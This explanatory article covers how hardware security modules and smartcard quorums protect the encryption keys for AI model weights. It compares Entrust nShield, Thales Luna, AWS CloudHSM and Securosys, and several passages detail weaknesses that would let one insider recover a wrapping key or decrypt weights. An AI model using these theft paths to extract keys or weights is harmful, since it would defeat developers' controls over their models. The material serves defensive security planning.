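# Hardware security modules unlocked by smartcard quorums, and the keys to model weights

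## What is a hardware security module, and why split control of its keys?

A hardware security module (HSM, or simply module) is a tamper-resistant computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them inside its casing. Other machines send it requests to encrypt, decrypt or sign something, and it returns the results. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines a module as a device that uses key material "without exposing it outside the cryptographic boundary of the hardware". Some modules are cards that plug into a server, and others are boxes on a network. Cloud providers also rent them out by the hour. Organizations use modules to protect keys whose theft would do great damage, such as those used to sign software, process card payments, encrypt databases or issue the certificates that identify websites.

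Many modules can keep a key locked until several people have taken part. An organization might hand out five smartcards and set the module to use a key only after any three of the five holders have inserted theirs. This rule is called a quorum and is written m of n, here 3 of 5, though Entrust, which makes the nShield modules, writes it K/N. One bribed or careless employee cannot use the key alone, and losing one card does not lock everyone out. AI developers have reason to want a quorum for the keys to their models, and the SL5 security standard for AI laboratories calls for dual authorization.

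### What the key protects

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. On disk they are ordinary files, reaching terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies them can skip nearly all the work of building the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, put reported training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, the model's structure before training, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model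 in 2024.

Developers therefore store the files encrypted. They still have to guard the key, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, while the weights take up terabytes. Anyone who has the encrypted files can use the key to recover the model, but the files are unreadable without it.

The key in turn needs protection, and the common answer is to encrypt it under a second key. This is envelope encryption. The key that encrypts the files is the data key, and the key that encrypts the data key is the wrapping key. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure for customers who encrypt their own data:

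1. The customer's machine generates a data key locally.
2. The same machine encrypts the files with it.
3. A central key service encrypts ("wraps") the data key under the wrapping key.
4. The customer stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted files.

To read the files, the customer fetches them along with the wrapped data key and sends the wrapped key to the service. The service unwraps it and returns the plaintext data key, which the customer's machine uses to decrypt the files. The wrapping key never leaves the service, but the plaintext data key does at every decryption. Google built the service to handle keys and limits each request to 64 KiB, which is enough for any data key but far too little for a weights file. A module would also decrypt a weights file too slowly.

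The wrapping key can be wrapped under a third key, and so on, but as AWS points out, one key must remain in plaintext so that the others can be decrypted. A hardware security module is built to hold that key.

### What a module does and does not do

Entrust's current card, the nShield 5s, is one example. It takes requests from an ordinary server, called the host, whose RAM is called host memory. A program on the host never handles the key itself. It asks the module to load a key, receives a handle (a reference to the loaded key), and names that handle when it requests operations. According to Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), the loaded key stays in plaintext in the module's own RAM until the program releases the handle. The module has a command that exports a key in plaintext, but in its certified mode the command works only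 for public keys. Secret keys leave the card only in encrypted files, which the host can keep on an ordinary disk and load back later.

AWS's rented modules let the customer go further by marking a key as non-exportable when creating it. The module will not release such a key, called non-extractable, even in encrypted form. Other keys can leave the module if they are wrapped, meaning encrypted. AWS also says that the module deletes its keys if sensors detect a breach of the casing, and that it locks an account after too many failed logins.

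A hardware security module does not control what an authorized user does with a key. It carries out any request that arrives with valid credentials, and it cannot distinguish a developer from an intruder who has taken over the developer's server. The intruder cannot copy the wrapping key but can use the module to unwrap every data key on the disk. Requiring a quorum of smartcards is one way to address this, because the intruder would also need the cards.

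### What FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certifies

Few buyers can open a module to check a vendor's description, so they rely on certificates. The usual certificate is for FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules that took effect in September 2019. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of the standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four levels of security across eleven areas and takes its detailed requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. A vendor has an accredited laboratory test the module. The laboratory sends its results to a validation program that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the program issues the certificate.

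Three of the eleven areas bear directly on keys and on the people who handle them. This table condenses an overview by atsec (2019), a security testing company:

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Separate roles and services | Login by role or by person | Login by person | Multi-factor login |
| Physical protection | Production-grade components | Opaque cover that shows traces of tampering | Strong enclosure or coating; detection of and response to tampering at covers and doors | Detection and response across a whole envelope; defense against deliberately induced faults |
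| Keys that people enter or take out by hand | Plaintext allowed | Plaintext allowed | Only encrypted, over a trusted channel or in split form | As Level 3 |

Level 3 is thus the lowest level that forbids anyone from typing in or carrying out a secret key in the clear. One permitted way to move a key is to split it among several people. However, atsec's overview lists no requirement for a quorum to use the keys in a Level 3 module, and a module that lets one logged-in person use every key can pass.

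Vendors also meet the level in different ways. AWS describes hardware that deletes its keys when someone breaches the casing. For the nShield 5s, Entrust lists a single physical mechanism, a hard, opaque layer of epoxy over the circuit board, and tells customers to check it for damage every month. The card also shuts down when its temperature or supply voltage leaves a set range (2 to 95 °C, 8 to 14.5 volts), because attackers sometimes use extreme conditions to cause errors.

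NIST's *Certificate #4765*, first issued for the nShield 5s in August 2024, applies only to the exact hardware revisions and firmware versions that the laboratory tested, and only if the customer installs and configures the card as Entrust prescribes. It covers only the components inside the cryptographic boundary, a perimeter defined by the vendor. Entrust sets this boundary at the heat sink and the edge of the epoxy. Its network appliance, the nShield 5c, contains the same card, but the rest of the appliance is outside the boundary, as is every host.

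One of the eleven areas, non-invasive security, covers attacks that work out a key from external signs such as power consumption. NIST named requirements of this kind as the main change from the previous version of the standard, yet the certificate lists the area as "N/A". A newer certificate for the same module, dated June 2026 in the certificate database behind sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*, has the same exception. The Level 3 rating therefore doesn't measure how well the card resists such attacks.

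The version of the standard matters too. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list in September 2026, though agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems. Entrust's previous card, the nShield Solo XC, has only a FIPS 140-2 certificate, and the company will not submit it for FIPS 140-3, according to Entrust's *nShield 5s certifications*. AWS steers customers from its older module type to a newer one with a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate. NIST also cautions that conformance, even to the current standard, is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and that the operator remains responsible for judging whether the protection is enough.

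### How to split a secret

The mathematics behind many quorums comes from *How to Share a Secret*, a two-page paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979). It begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, the smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. That many locks are needed because for every group of five there must be at least one lock that none of them can open, and eleven people form 462 different groups of five.

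Cutting a key into pieces is no better. If two people each hold half of a 256-bit key, each knows 128 of its bits, and losing either half destroys the key. Shamir wanted to divide a secret into pieces, now usually called shares, so that any m of them restore it but m − 1 reveal nothing about it.

The idea for a 2-of-3 split is that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, at x = 0, and each person receives one other point on the line. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number: after every step, keep only the remainder on division by that prime. Take the prime 13 and the secret 9. The person who splits the secret draws a slope at random from the numbers 0 to 12, say 6, which gives the line

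q(x) = 9 + 6x (mod 13).

The three shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- Share 1: 9 + 6 = 15, which leaves 2.
- Share 2: 9 + 12 = 21, which leaves 8.
- Share 3: 9 + 18 = 27, which leaves 1.

Suppose the holders of shares 1 and 3 meet. From x = 1 to x = 3, the line's height goes from 2 to 1, a change of −1, which is 12 modulo 13. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 6; because 13 is prime, no other number from 0 to 12 gives 12 modulo 13 when doubled. The secret is the height at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, which is 2 − 6 = −4, or 9 modulo 13. Shares 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, give the same secret.

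Someone who holds only share 1 knows just that the line passes through height 2 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 2, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 1, and a secret of 12 would mean a slope of 3. Each of the thirteen possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all thirteen slopes were equally likely to be drawn, so all thirteen secrets remain equally likely. The holder knows no more about the secret than somebody without a share, and no amount of computing power changes that. This secrecy depends on using remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a holder whose share was 15 would know that the secret was less than 15.

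A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, and in general m shares determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. For a real key, the prime has to be larger than the key, or the key has to be cut into blocks that are split separately.

Shamir also showed how to replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same height at x = 0. With slope 10, the shares of the secret 9 become 6, 3 and 0. Combining old share 1 with new share 2 gives 2 − 1 = 1, the wrong answer. Two old shares still give 9, so an organization that reissues its cards after an employee leaves also has to destroy enough of the old ones that no quorum of them remains.

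### The moment the shares come together

The scheme protects a key only while nobody is using it, because using the key requires putting it back together. In Shamir's example, a company's executives each carry a magnetic card with one share of the key that signs the company's checks. The signing device accepts any three cards, computes a temporary copy of the key, signs, and later destroys the copy. The device holds the whole key while it signs, so someone who had altered it to keep a copy could then sign checks without the cards. Shamir's remark that the device contains no secret of its own, and so needs no protection against inspection, is true only between signatures.

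If an ordinary server replaces the signing device, three holders insert their cards, and a program reads the shares into memory and combines them. The finished key is then in host memory as 32 unencrypted bytes. The server's administrator can read the memory of any program running on it, and so can an intruder who has gained administrator rights. On a rented virtual machine, the operator of the physical computer can also take a snapshot of the entire memory. A crash may write the key to disk. In Shamir's company, a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge a signature, but a dishonest administrator of this server could do it alone after three honest colleagues insert their cards.

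The theft leaves no trace on the cards, and the holders cannot detect it. The thief can then decrypt any copy of the files, anywhere, without anyone's approval. Issuing new shares of the same key does not help, because the stolen key still works. The developer can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but a thief who already has the old encrypted files can still decrypt them.

Combining the shares inside a module is supposed to remove this moment. Entrust writes that the shares enter the nShield 5s encrypted, and that the module reassembles the secret once it has enough of them. The host passes along data it cannot read.

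For model weights, the value of this arrangement depends on two questions. The first is whether the key stays out of host memory, given that the host relays the shares, starts every operation and receives the results. The second is what happens to the data key, and to the cardholders' control over it, when other machines must decrypt the weights outside the module to run the model on GPUs or similar chips.

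## How do smartcards unlock a key inside an nShield module?

The smartcards for an nShield module carry shares of an intermediate key called a logical token. The protected key, such as the wrapping key for a model's weights, is stored in an encrypted file on the host's disk. The module must rebuild the token from enough cards before it can decrypt that file. Reading the cards also requires the module key, which stays inside the module, so three cardholders with a laptop cannot rebuild the token. Administrators' cards work differently, and a quorum of them can undo most of this protection.

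### The Security World

A Security World is a group of nShield modules that share one module key. According to Entrust's *Security Worlds*, it also includes an administrator card set, whose quorum controls the group and its recovery; optional operator card sets, whose quorums unlock application keys (the keys that programs use); and encrypted data on the hosts. A smartcard can belong to only one set.

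The module key is now an AES key. According to Entrust's *Security World Keys* (2026), it survives a reset of the module, and programs on the host normally get no handle to it. The module stores it encrypted under another key that is unique to the device and its firmware version. A firmware upgrade makes the stored copy unreadable, so the administrators must use their cards to load the module key again after each upgrade.

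Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* describes three levels of protection for an application key, and whoever creates the key chooses one. A key protected directly by the module key needs no card or passphrase, so any copy of the right application can use it on any server with a module of that Security World. Entrust considers this suitable for web servers that have to recover immediately after a restart. A softcard adds a passphrase. Only an operator card set can require several people. If someone protects the wrapping key with just the module key or a softcard, it has no quorum, however many cards the company has handed out.

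### Writing five cards

Suppose an AI developer wants any three of five employees to be able to unlock the wrapping key for its weights. An administrator runs Entrust's createocs tool and sets the quorum to 3/5. (Without that setting, the tool makes a set of one card that works alone.) The tool relies on three commands to the module, which Entrust's *nCore API commands* documents:

1. **FormatToken** prepares a blank card. The module combines the module key with the card's unique identity to make an authentication key for that card.
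2. **GenerateLogicalToken** makes the token. The module generates a random key, attaches the numbers 3 and 5 to it and encrypts it under the module key. The host receives a handle and a hash, which is a fingerprint that identifies the token without revealing it.
3. **WriteShare** writes one share to one card, so the host issues it five times. The module splits the encrypted token into shares. For each share it derives a separate key from the module key, the card's passphrase (if there is one) and some additional data. It encrypts the share under that key and writes it to the card.

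Whenever someone inserts the card later, the card and the module run a challenge-response exchange, in which one side sends a random number and the other must return the answer that only the right key produces. A module from another Security World does not have the right key, so it cannot read the card.

The module encrypts the token before splitting it, so combining the shares yields only a ciphertext, whereas in Shamir's example three executives' cards restored the secret itself. If three nShield operators somehow copied the data off their cards, they would need the module key twice, first for the share keys, which depend on it, and then to decrypt the ciphertext. Their quorum therefore works only at a module of their own Security World. Someone with a module but only two cards is one share short, and if the splitting hides the secret as completely as Shamir's scheme does, two shares reveal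 nothing about the token.

Each card can have its own passphrase. A holder can change it without the other four cards, because the module needs only that card, the old passphrase and the module key to decrypt the share and encrypt it again.

### Tying the wrapping key to the cards

The cards do not protect anything yet. The administrator next uses the GenerateKey command to have the module generate the wrapping key. Every key generated this way comes with an access control list, which specifies what the module may do with the key and under what conditions.

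For a key protected by a card set, the standard list in Entrust's software lets the module write an encrypted copy of the key only once, and only under one particular token, identified by its hash. The list also sets the weakest token the module may accept, which here needs at least three cards from a set of no more than five. The module makes the copy immediately, using the command MakeBlob to encrypt the wrapping key and its list under the token. The host then saves the result to disk as a file that Entrust calls a blob.

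When the module later loads the key from this file, it drops the permission to write copies. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could wait until three people had unlocked the key, then have the module save another copy under the intruder's own one-card set. Changing a key's protection requires authorization from the security officer's key, which only the administrator cards unlock.

The module can also run in a mode that follows FIPS 140 Level 3. In that mode, creating a key or an operator card set requires only one card from any existing set, even where the sets have a quorum of three.

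### Presenting three cards

Later, a program on the host needs the wrapping key. Entrust's *nCore v13.9.5 Developer Tutorial* (2026) describes the commands that the program sends:

1. **LoadLogicalToken** names the token by its hash and states its quorum, which must match the one set at creation. The module sets aside memory for the shares and returns a handle.
2. **ReadShare** reads the first card. The program gives the card slot, the share number and the passphrase, which thus passes through the host in this case. The module decrypts the share and replies that two are still missing.
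3. The second and third cardholders insert their cards, and the program repeats ReadShare for each. The replies are one and then zero. At zero, the module assembles the token by itself.
4. **LoadBlob** sends the encrypted key file from the host's disk, together with the token's handle. The module decrypts the file with the token and returns a handle for the wrapping key.

The program can now send the module a wrapped data key and the handle of the wrapping key that should decrypt it. Throughout the procedure, the host has received only handles and a running count of the shares still missing.

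After a wrong passphrase, the module keeps the shares it has already read, and the holder can try again. All three holders have to start over only if the final assembly fails, which means that a share is corrupt. If the program disconnects halfway, the host software sends the module a command to discard the unfinished token.

The three employees may have approved more than they think. One card set can protect many keys for several applications, and the token opens all of those keys' files. If the developer uses the same five cards for the weights and a routine signing key, three people who insert their cards for the signing key also let the program load the wrapping key. ReadShare also has no field for the purpose of the request, so the holders have to trust whoever asked for their cards. With a separate card set for the weights, approving the signing key would no longer unlock the wrapping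 key, but the holders would still have to trust the person asking.

The approval also lasts beyond a single operation. By default the wrapping key stays usable until someone removes the last card, and other settings can extend or limit that time.

### Cards in another building

Cardholders often work far from the data center. Entrust has two features for this, which differ in where the protected connection begins.

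With Remote Operator, the holder inserts the card at a nearby module of the same Security World, and this module sends the share to the one in the data center. The two modules first exchange keys to set up what Entrust calls an impath, or intermodule path. In that exchange, each side specifies which modules it will accept at the other end, for instance only those with a particular module key. The hosts between them relay encrypted messages, and the receiving module accepts each message only once, so replaying a recorded message does not work. The developer must allow remote reading when creating the card set.

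Remote Administration does not need the second module, because the secure channel begins on the smartcard itself. It requires special cards, which only Entrust supplies. The card and the module in the data center set up the channel before the module reads or writes any share. Entrust describes the channel as secure against eavesdroppers and active attackers, who can alter or insert messages. The computers in between, including the module's own host, cannot read the traffic they carry. Staff can use the feature to create card sets as well as present them, and it also works for administrator cards.

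Either feature protects the share in transit but doesn't show the holder which keys the host will load afterwards. A holder who never visits the data center also has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

### What a thief would need

The table applies the mechanism to the developer's 3-of-5 card set, on the assumption that the thief knows the passphrases of any stolen cards and that the disk holds the wrapping key's file, the wrapped data keys and the encrypted weights.

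| The thief has | What is missing | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Three operator cards, no module | The module key and the wrapping key's file | Nothing. The shares are unreadable without the module key. |
| A module of the Security World and two operator cards | One more card and the wrapping key's file | Read two shares, which do not reveal the token. In Level 3 mode, authorize new keys and new operator card sets. |
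| The host's disk | The module key and three cards | Keep the files, but decrypt none of them. |
| All of these | Nothing | Load the wrapping key, unwrap every data key and decrypt the weights. |

The module in the second row must still contain the module key. Unplugging the module does not erase the key, because the module keeps it in permanent storage. A thief who has both the module and a copy of the disk can use every key directly under the module key, even without any cards.

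A thief who has the cards and the module but not the passphrases must guess them, and the module slows the guessing. According to Entrust, each wrong passphrase adds four seconds to a penalty that decays over time, and the module waits before checking another passphrase whenever the penalty has reached 14 seconds. This delay protects a random passphrase, but not one that a colleague could guess within a few hundred tries.

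Copying the files on the disk is the hardest theft to notice, because the originals stay in place, whereas an employee will eventually notice a missing card. Entrust tells customers to back up these files by their normal procedures and says that it would not matter if an attacker obtained them. That is true as long as the attacker does not also obtain the administrator cards.

### The administrator cards and the null module key

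The administrator card set comes into being with the Security World, and Entrust advises keeping it locked away from the modules. Its cards carry shares of up to nine logical tokens, each of which protects a different key. This table condenses the list in Entrust's application note:

| Token | The key it protects | Encrypted under | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTNSO | The security officer's key, which authorizes changes to other keys | Null module key | Always the full quorum |
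| LTM | The Security World's module key | Null module key | Always the full quorum |
| LTR | The recovery key, which opens backup copies of application keys | Module key | Full quorum, unless set otherwise at creation |
| LTP | The key that recovers forgotten passphrases | Module key | Full quorum, unless set otherwise at creation |
| Four others | Keys that authorize special functions, such as setting the clock and debugging | Module key | Full quorum, unless set otherwise at creation |
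| LTFIPS | The key that authorizes the creation of keys in Level 3 mode | Module key | One |

The null module key in the first two rows is a constant built into the firmware. For AES it is all zeros. Entrust prints it in the manual and describes it as "not capable of providing any confidentiality".

Entrust uses the constant because the commands for making and loading tokens always require a module key, and a new module has no other key to start from. The module gets the Security World's module key from the administrator cards, so it must be able to read those cards before it has that key.

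The module key therefore does not protect these two tokens, although it protects operator cards twice over. Encrypting the tokens under a public constant adds no security. The module also derives the share keys from that constant, the card's passphrase and some additional data, and only the passphrase is clearly secret. The tokens' protection comes from the split across the cards, any passphrases, and whatever makes it difficult to read the data off a card.

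### Restoring everything on another module

A quorum of administrators with a copy of the Security World's data can load the module key onto another nShield module. This is a feature, which customers need when hardware breaks or when they add modules:

1. Staff initialize the new module, which erases any module keys it had.
2. The administrators insert their cards, and the module rebuilds the tokens LTNSO and LTM with the help of the null module key.
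3. The module uses LTM to decrypt the Security World's module key, which lies encrypted in a file on the hosts and in their backups, and stores it permanently.

The new module can now load every key that lies directly under the module key, and it can read the operator cards. It needs nothing from the old module, so a thief with the cards, their passphrases and a backup could do the same on their own module. Entrust's guide says at the start that an attacker needs all the components of a Security World before gaining any information. That is inconsistent with the mechanism and with the guide's later warning that an attacker with the administrator set and a copy of the recovery data could re-create the Security World.

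A setting called recovery, which is on by default, determines whether the administrators can also get the wrapping key behind the 3-of-5 set. If it is on, the module encrypts a second copy of each new application key with the public half of the recovery key, so creating a key doesn't require the administrator cards. If the operators lose too many cards, the administrators unlock the private half, and an Entrust tool called rocs uses it to put the application key under a new operator card set.

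The administrators can do this without operator cards, so they have a second way to reach the wrapping key. The number of people needed to abuse the key is therefore the smaller of the two quorums. If the developer has a 3-of-5 operator set and a 2-of-3 administrator set, two people are enough.

A customer can unintentionally weaken the second way further. In the list of tokens, the recovery key can have a lower threshold than the administrator set as a whole. According to Entrust, the recovery key also authorizes ordinary uses of the keys it opens, such as decryption, and the security officer's key is needed only to change or export them. So if someone sets the recovery threshold to one when creating the Security World, a single administrator card at a working module is enough to use the wrapping key.

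The developer can turn recovery off for the whole Security World or for one key, but only when creating it. Nobody can add recovery data later, and Entrust warns that customers cannot securely remove it either. Using a wrapping key without recovery data requires three of the five operator cards on any module, including a restored one. If the employees lose three cards, they permanently lose the key and every data key that exists only in a copy wrapped under it. Entrust suggests turning recovery off for especially important keys, or issuing a new key if the old card set goes missing. A quorum of administrators can always recover keys directly under the module key.

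After the administrator cards are replaced, the old set still works with an old copy of the data, perhaps on a backup tape, much as Shamir's old shares still restored the old secret. Entrust recommends erasing the old cards as soon as the new ones exist. Its command-line replacement tool also keeps the original quorum, so a developer that chose one administrator card out of three cannot use it to raise that number.

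### Restoring keys outside a module

Recovering the keys outside any module is more serious, because no access control list limits what anyone can do with them in ordinary computer memory. How hard this is depends mainly on the mode the customer chose when creating the Security World.

Outside Level 3 mode, a quorum of administrators can extract keys in plaintext. A recoverable key's access control list lets the module export it in plaintext if the security officer's key authorizes the export. The module key has a similar permission, because replacing the administrator cards depends on it. Entrust says that control of an administrator quorum is enough to recover the plaintext of any key directly under the module key. The guide to Security Worlds gives Level 2 as the default mode, so customers have this exposure unless they change it.

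Level 3 mode blocks this plaintext export. Customers who follow Entrust's instructions for the nShield 5s select this mode when they create the Security World. The administrators may still be able to get around the restriction, because their authorization also lets the module make encrypted copies of a key, and the sample access control list in Entrust's application note does not restrict which key does the encrypting. If the same holds in Level 3 mode, a quorum could have the module encrypt the wrapping key under a public key whose private half is on someone's laptop, then decrypt it on that laptop. The published description suggests this is possible, but the attack has not been demonstrated.

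A thief could also try to bypass the module and read the shares of LTM directly from the administrator cards. A module fresh from the factory can rebuild the token from the cards, so the calculation cannot depend on a secret in the customer's old module. Ordinary software could therefore rebuild the token, decrypt the module key from the backup and open the files under it. But nShield cards keep shares in a separate storage area that the commands for reading ordinary files do not reach, so the thief would have to break the card's chip or imitate a module convincingly. Entrust makes imitation harder by giving each module a permanent signing key and a factory certificate, called a warrant, that ties this key to the module's serial number. A card that checked the warrant could reject anything except a genuine module.

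Exposing the module key also weakens the protection of the operator cards. Three operators who could read the shares off their cards would no longer need a module, though someone with only two cards would still be one share short.

The administrator cards for a Security World that protects model weights therefore need at least as much care as the operator cards. Administrators need them for every firmware upgrade and every additional module, so the cards cannot stay in a safe forever.

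### Softcards

A softcard imitates a smartcard in software. It is a logical token with a single share, so its quorum is always one of one. The module writes the share to a file on the host, and the holder proves their identity with a passphrase. To load the softcard, the program on the host passes the file's contents to the module with the command InsertSoftToken. The module then checks the passphrase and rebuilds the token as it would from a card.

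Softcards have the same cryptographic protection as operator cards with a quorum of one. The module encrypts the token under the module key and derives the share key from the module key and the passphrase, so the softcard file is useless on a computer without a module of the right Security World. Entrust considers softcards more secure than keys protected directly by the module key, but less secure than operator cards because loading one doesn't require a physical object. Softcards are easier to keep available because employees have no card to forget.

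The weakness of a softcard for protecting model weights is that only one person or program has to know the passphrase. An intruder on the host already has the softcard file and a connection to the module, and if an automated service loads the softcard, the passphrase is probably on the same machine too. Without the passphrase, the intruder has to guess it through the module, and the penalty for wrong passphrases slows each attempt. If the module key leaves the module, an attacker could avoid that delay by testing guesses against the file on as many computers as they can afford.

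With Entrust's recovery tool, administrators can move keys from one operator card set to another or from one softcard to another, but not between a card set and a softcard.

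## Do other modules combine shares or count approvals?

Some combine shares and others count approvals. An nShield module cannot decrypt the wrapping key until enough cards have supplied shares of the token that protects it. In Thales's Luna modules, the holders' shares restore a login secret instead. With AWS CloudHSM and Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, people sign approvals instead of holding shares, and the provider's equipment counts the signatures. Customers of Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM need a quorum only to rebuild a module they have lost.

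All of these vendors use the word quorum, so a buyer has to look closer to learn what each quorum prevents. One way is to ask what else would have to fail before a dishonest employee with a valid login, access to the host, and one card or signing key could decrypt a data key for the weights.

### Thales Luna: shares of a login secret

Luna customers choose at purchase between modules that accept passwords and modules that require PED keys, which are small USB devices. PED stands for PIN Entry Device, a handheld keypad with its own connection to the module. With a PED, nobody types a secret on the host, so a keylogger there cannot capture the login.

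According to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the module generates a separate secret for each role and stores it on PED keys of a particular color. A black key logs in the Crypto Officer, who creates and uses keys. A gray key logs in the Crypto User, who can only use existing keys. A red key identifies a domain, the group of modules that may copy keys to one another.

The customer can split any of these secrets across up to 16 PED keys and choose how many a login requires. With a 3-of-5 split of the black key, three holders plug their keys into the PED in turn and enter any PINs they have set. The module checks each piece as it arrives. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, a piece must belong to the right role and secret, and nobody can present the same piece twice. After three valid pieces, the module restores the secret and logs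 the Crypto Officer in.

According to Thales's current manual, the module's firmware combines the pieces. According to an older edition of the same page, the PED combined them and the module was "unaware of secret sharing". A PED of that kind briefly held the complete login secret, so someone who had altered the device could have kept a copy. In the newer design, the PED no longer combines the pieces, but they still pass through it, so an altered PED might collect a quorum of them over several logins. A developer that relies on Luna modules has to guard the PED as well as the PED keys.

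If the Luna module only compares the restored login secret with a stored value, a firmware flaw that skipped the comparison would let the dishonest employee in without any PED key. Skipping the comparison would not be enough if the module also encrypts its stored keys under that secret. Thales' chapter on PED keys describes the secret as a login credential, so a buyer should ask the company whether it also encrypts the stored keys.

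A setting called activation matters more in everyday use, because applications cannot gather three people every time they need a data key. Thales lets customers activate the Crypto Officer and Crypto User roles. Once a quorum has logged in, the module caches the secret, and applications log in with a second credential, an ordinary password, until the module restarts or loses power. During that time the dishonest employee needs only the password, which probably sits in a configuration file on the host, to use the wrapping key inside the module. The password alone should not let them copy the key to another Luna module, because Thales requires both the black and the red PED keys for backing up and restoring keys.

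### AWS CloudHSM: signatures on a token

In CloudHSM, AWS's service for renting modules, the complete wrapping key is always in the module. Each approver has a private signing key, and the module keeps the matching public key on record. The service has two main kinds of users: administrators, who manage accounts, and crypto users, who own and use keys. An operation that requires a quorum takes three steps:

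1. The user who wants to perform the operation asks the module for a token and saves it as a file.
2. The approvers sign the token with their private keys. In the procedure that AWS describes for an older command-line tool, they do this outside the module and may use any signing method.
3. The user submits the command along with the signed token. The module checks the signatures and carries out the command if there are enough of them.

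This token is a request for approval, and a thief who copies it learns nothing about the key. It is unrelated to nShield's logical token.

The older tool prints a token's identification number, the type of service, the module in the cluster, a key handle, and the user who requested the token. In the newer tool, a user also generates a token for a service, AWS's term for a category of operations. Approvers therefore seem to approve a kind of operation rather than a particular one. Someone who signs so that a colleague can unwrap last month's model may be unable to tell from the token which model the colleague will unwrap.

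Each key has two quorum values, one for using the key and one for managing it. A crypto user sets both when creating, importing or unwrapping the key. In an example from AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI*, the owner of a new key shares it with three colleagues and requires four approvals to manage it but two to use it. Neither value can exceed eight or the number of people with access to the key. If the owner sets no values, both are zero and one person can do everything.

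AWS lists the operations that each quorum covers:

| Category | Who performs the operations | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Key usage | Crypto users | Sign |
| Key management | Crypto users | Wrap, unwrap, share, unshare, change attributes |
| Users | Administrators | Create or delete a user, change a password, change multi-factor login |
| Quorum | Administrators | Change an administrative quorum value |
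| Cluster | Administrators | Change the settings for client certificates (on one module type only) |

Wrapping exports a copy of one key encrypted under another, and either key may have a quorum. According to AWS's *Reference for CloudHSM CLI commands*, the wrap command accepts one approval file for the wrapping key and another for the exported key. AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* describes a similar approval file for signing, which the module requires only if the key's usage quorum is greater than one.

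The administrators' quorums also matter for the keys. An administrator can change anyone's password, and AWS lists the command that registers a public key for quorum approval as an administrator command. An administrator who could take over several crypto users' accounts and register new public keys for them could sign every approval alone. Requiring a quorum for password changes makes this harder, but the customer has to turn it on. AWS also notes that customers may have to raise the quorum for quorum changes above one before they can change the quorum for user accounts. Until someone raises it, a single administrator controls the quorum sizes.

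### What happens to decryption in CloudHSM

The usage quorum covers signing but not plain decryption. The May 2026 version of AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* still lists signing, sharing, wrapping, unwrapping and attribute changes, but not decryption. The July 2026 command reference has commands for signing with a key but none for decrypting data with one.

The omission hardly matters to a company that signs software, but it may matter to a developer that guards weights, because decryption may be the operation that recovers the data key. The usual wrapping key is a symmetric AES key, and a server can send the module a wrapped data key and ask it to decrypt the key as if it were ordinary data. In its own example, AWS creates an AES key that is permitted to decrypt and gives it a usage quorum of two, but does not say whether the quorum applies to decryption. According to the published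 list, it does not, so any crypto user with access to the key could recover the data key alone.

The quorum could even make the key easier to misuse. AWS requires the owner to share a key with enough people to reach its quorum, and those people can use the key in cryptographic operations. A management quorum of four therefore gives at least four accounts access to the key. If decryption needs no approval, an intruder can use the key by breaking into any one of them, whereas without the quorum the owner could have kept the key to one account.

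Attaching approvals from an application would also be difficult. Applications usually reach a module through a standard programming interface, such as PKCS#11 or Java's cryptography library. In *M of N authentication for signing encrypting operations*, an older thread on AWS's support forum, JordiCJ asked whether a program could handle CloudHSM's quorum tokens. The CloudHSM team replied that neither interface offered a reasonable way to do it, and that customers saw quorum keys as mainly for people working at a command line. The team said it was working on ways to build quorums into applications, but AWS still documents approvals under the command-line tool.

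A developer can avoid the gap by creating a wrapping key that may unwrap but not decrypt. CloudHSM has separate attributes for the two operations, and both are off in AWS's example of a basic AES key. With a management quorum of three, unwrapping a data key takes three approvals, and so does changing the wrapping key's attributes later to allow decryption. Before relying on this setup, the developer should log in as a single crypto user and confirm that the module refuses both the unwrap and the attribute change.

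Decryption returns the data key to the host in plaintext, whereas unwrapping stores it in the cluster as a new key. The person who runs the unwrap command sets the new key's quorum values and attributes. If they leave the quorum values at zero and allow export, they may be able to wrap the data key under a key of their own and take it away without further approval. The approvers cannot rule this out by reading the token, so they have to know exactly which command their colleague will run.

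AWS's list also omits key deletion, although crypto users have a command for it. So one dishonest employee may be able to destroy the wrapping key, even if they cannot use it. Without a backup of that key, the developer could no longer decrypt its stored weights.

### Securosys: a count that includes decryption

Securosys, another module maker, also counts approvals, and the policy that customers can attach to a key covers decrypting as well as signing and unwrapping. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* describes separate rules for using the key, changing the policy, blocking the key and unblocking it. Each approver is represented by a public key, and the customer can sort approvers into groups with their own quorums. In one of the company's examples, decryption requires approval from one of seven board members and three of six security officers. A rule can also offer alternatives, so that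 either two board members or four security officers may sign.

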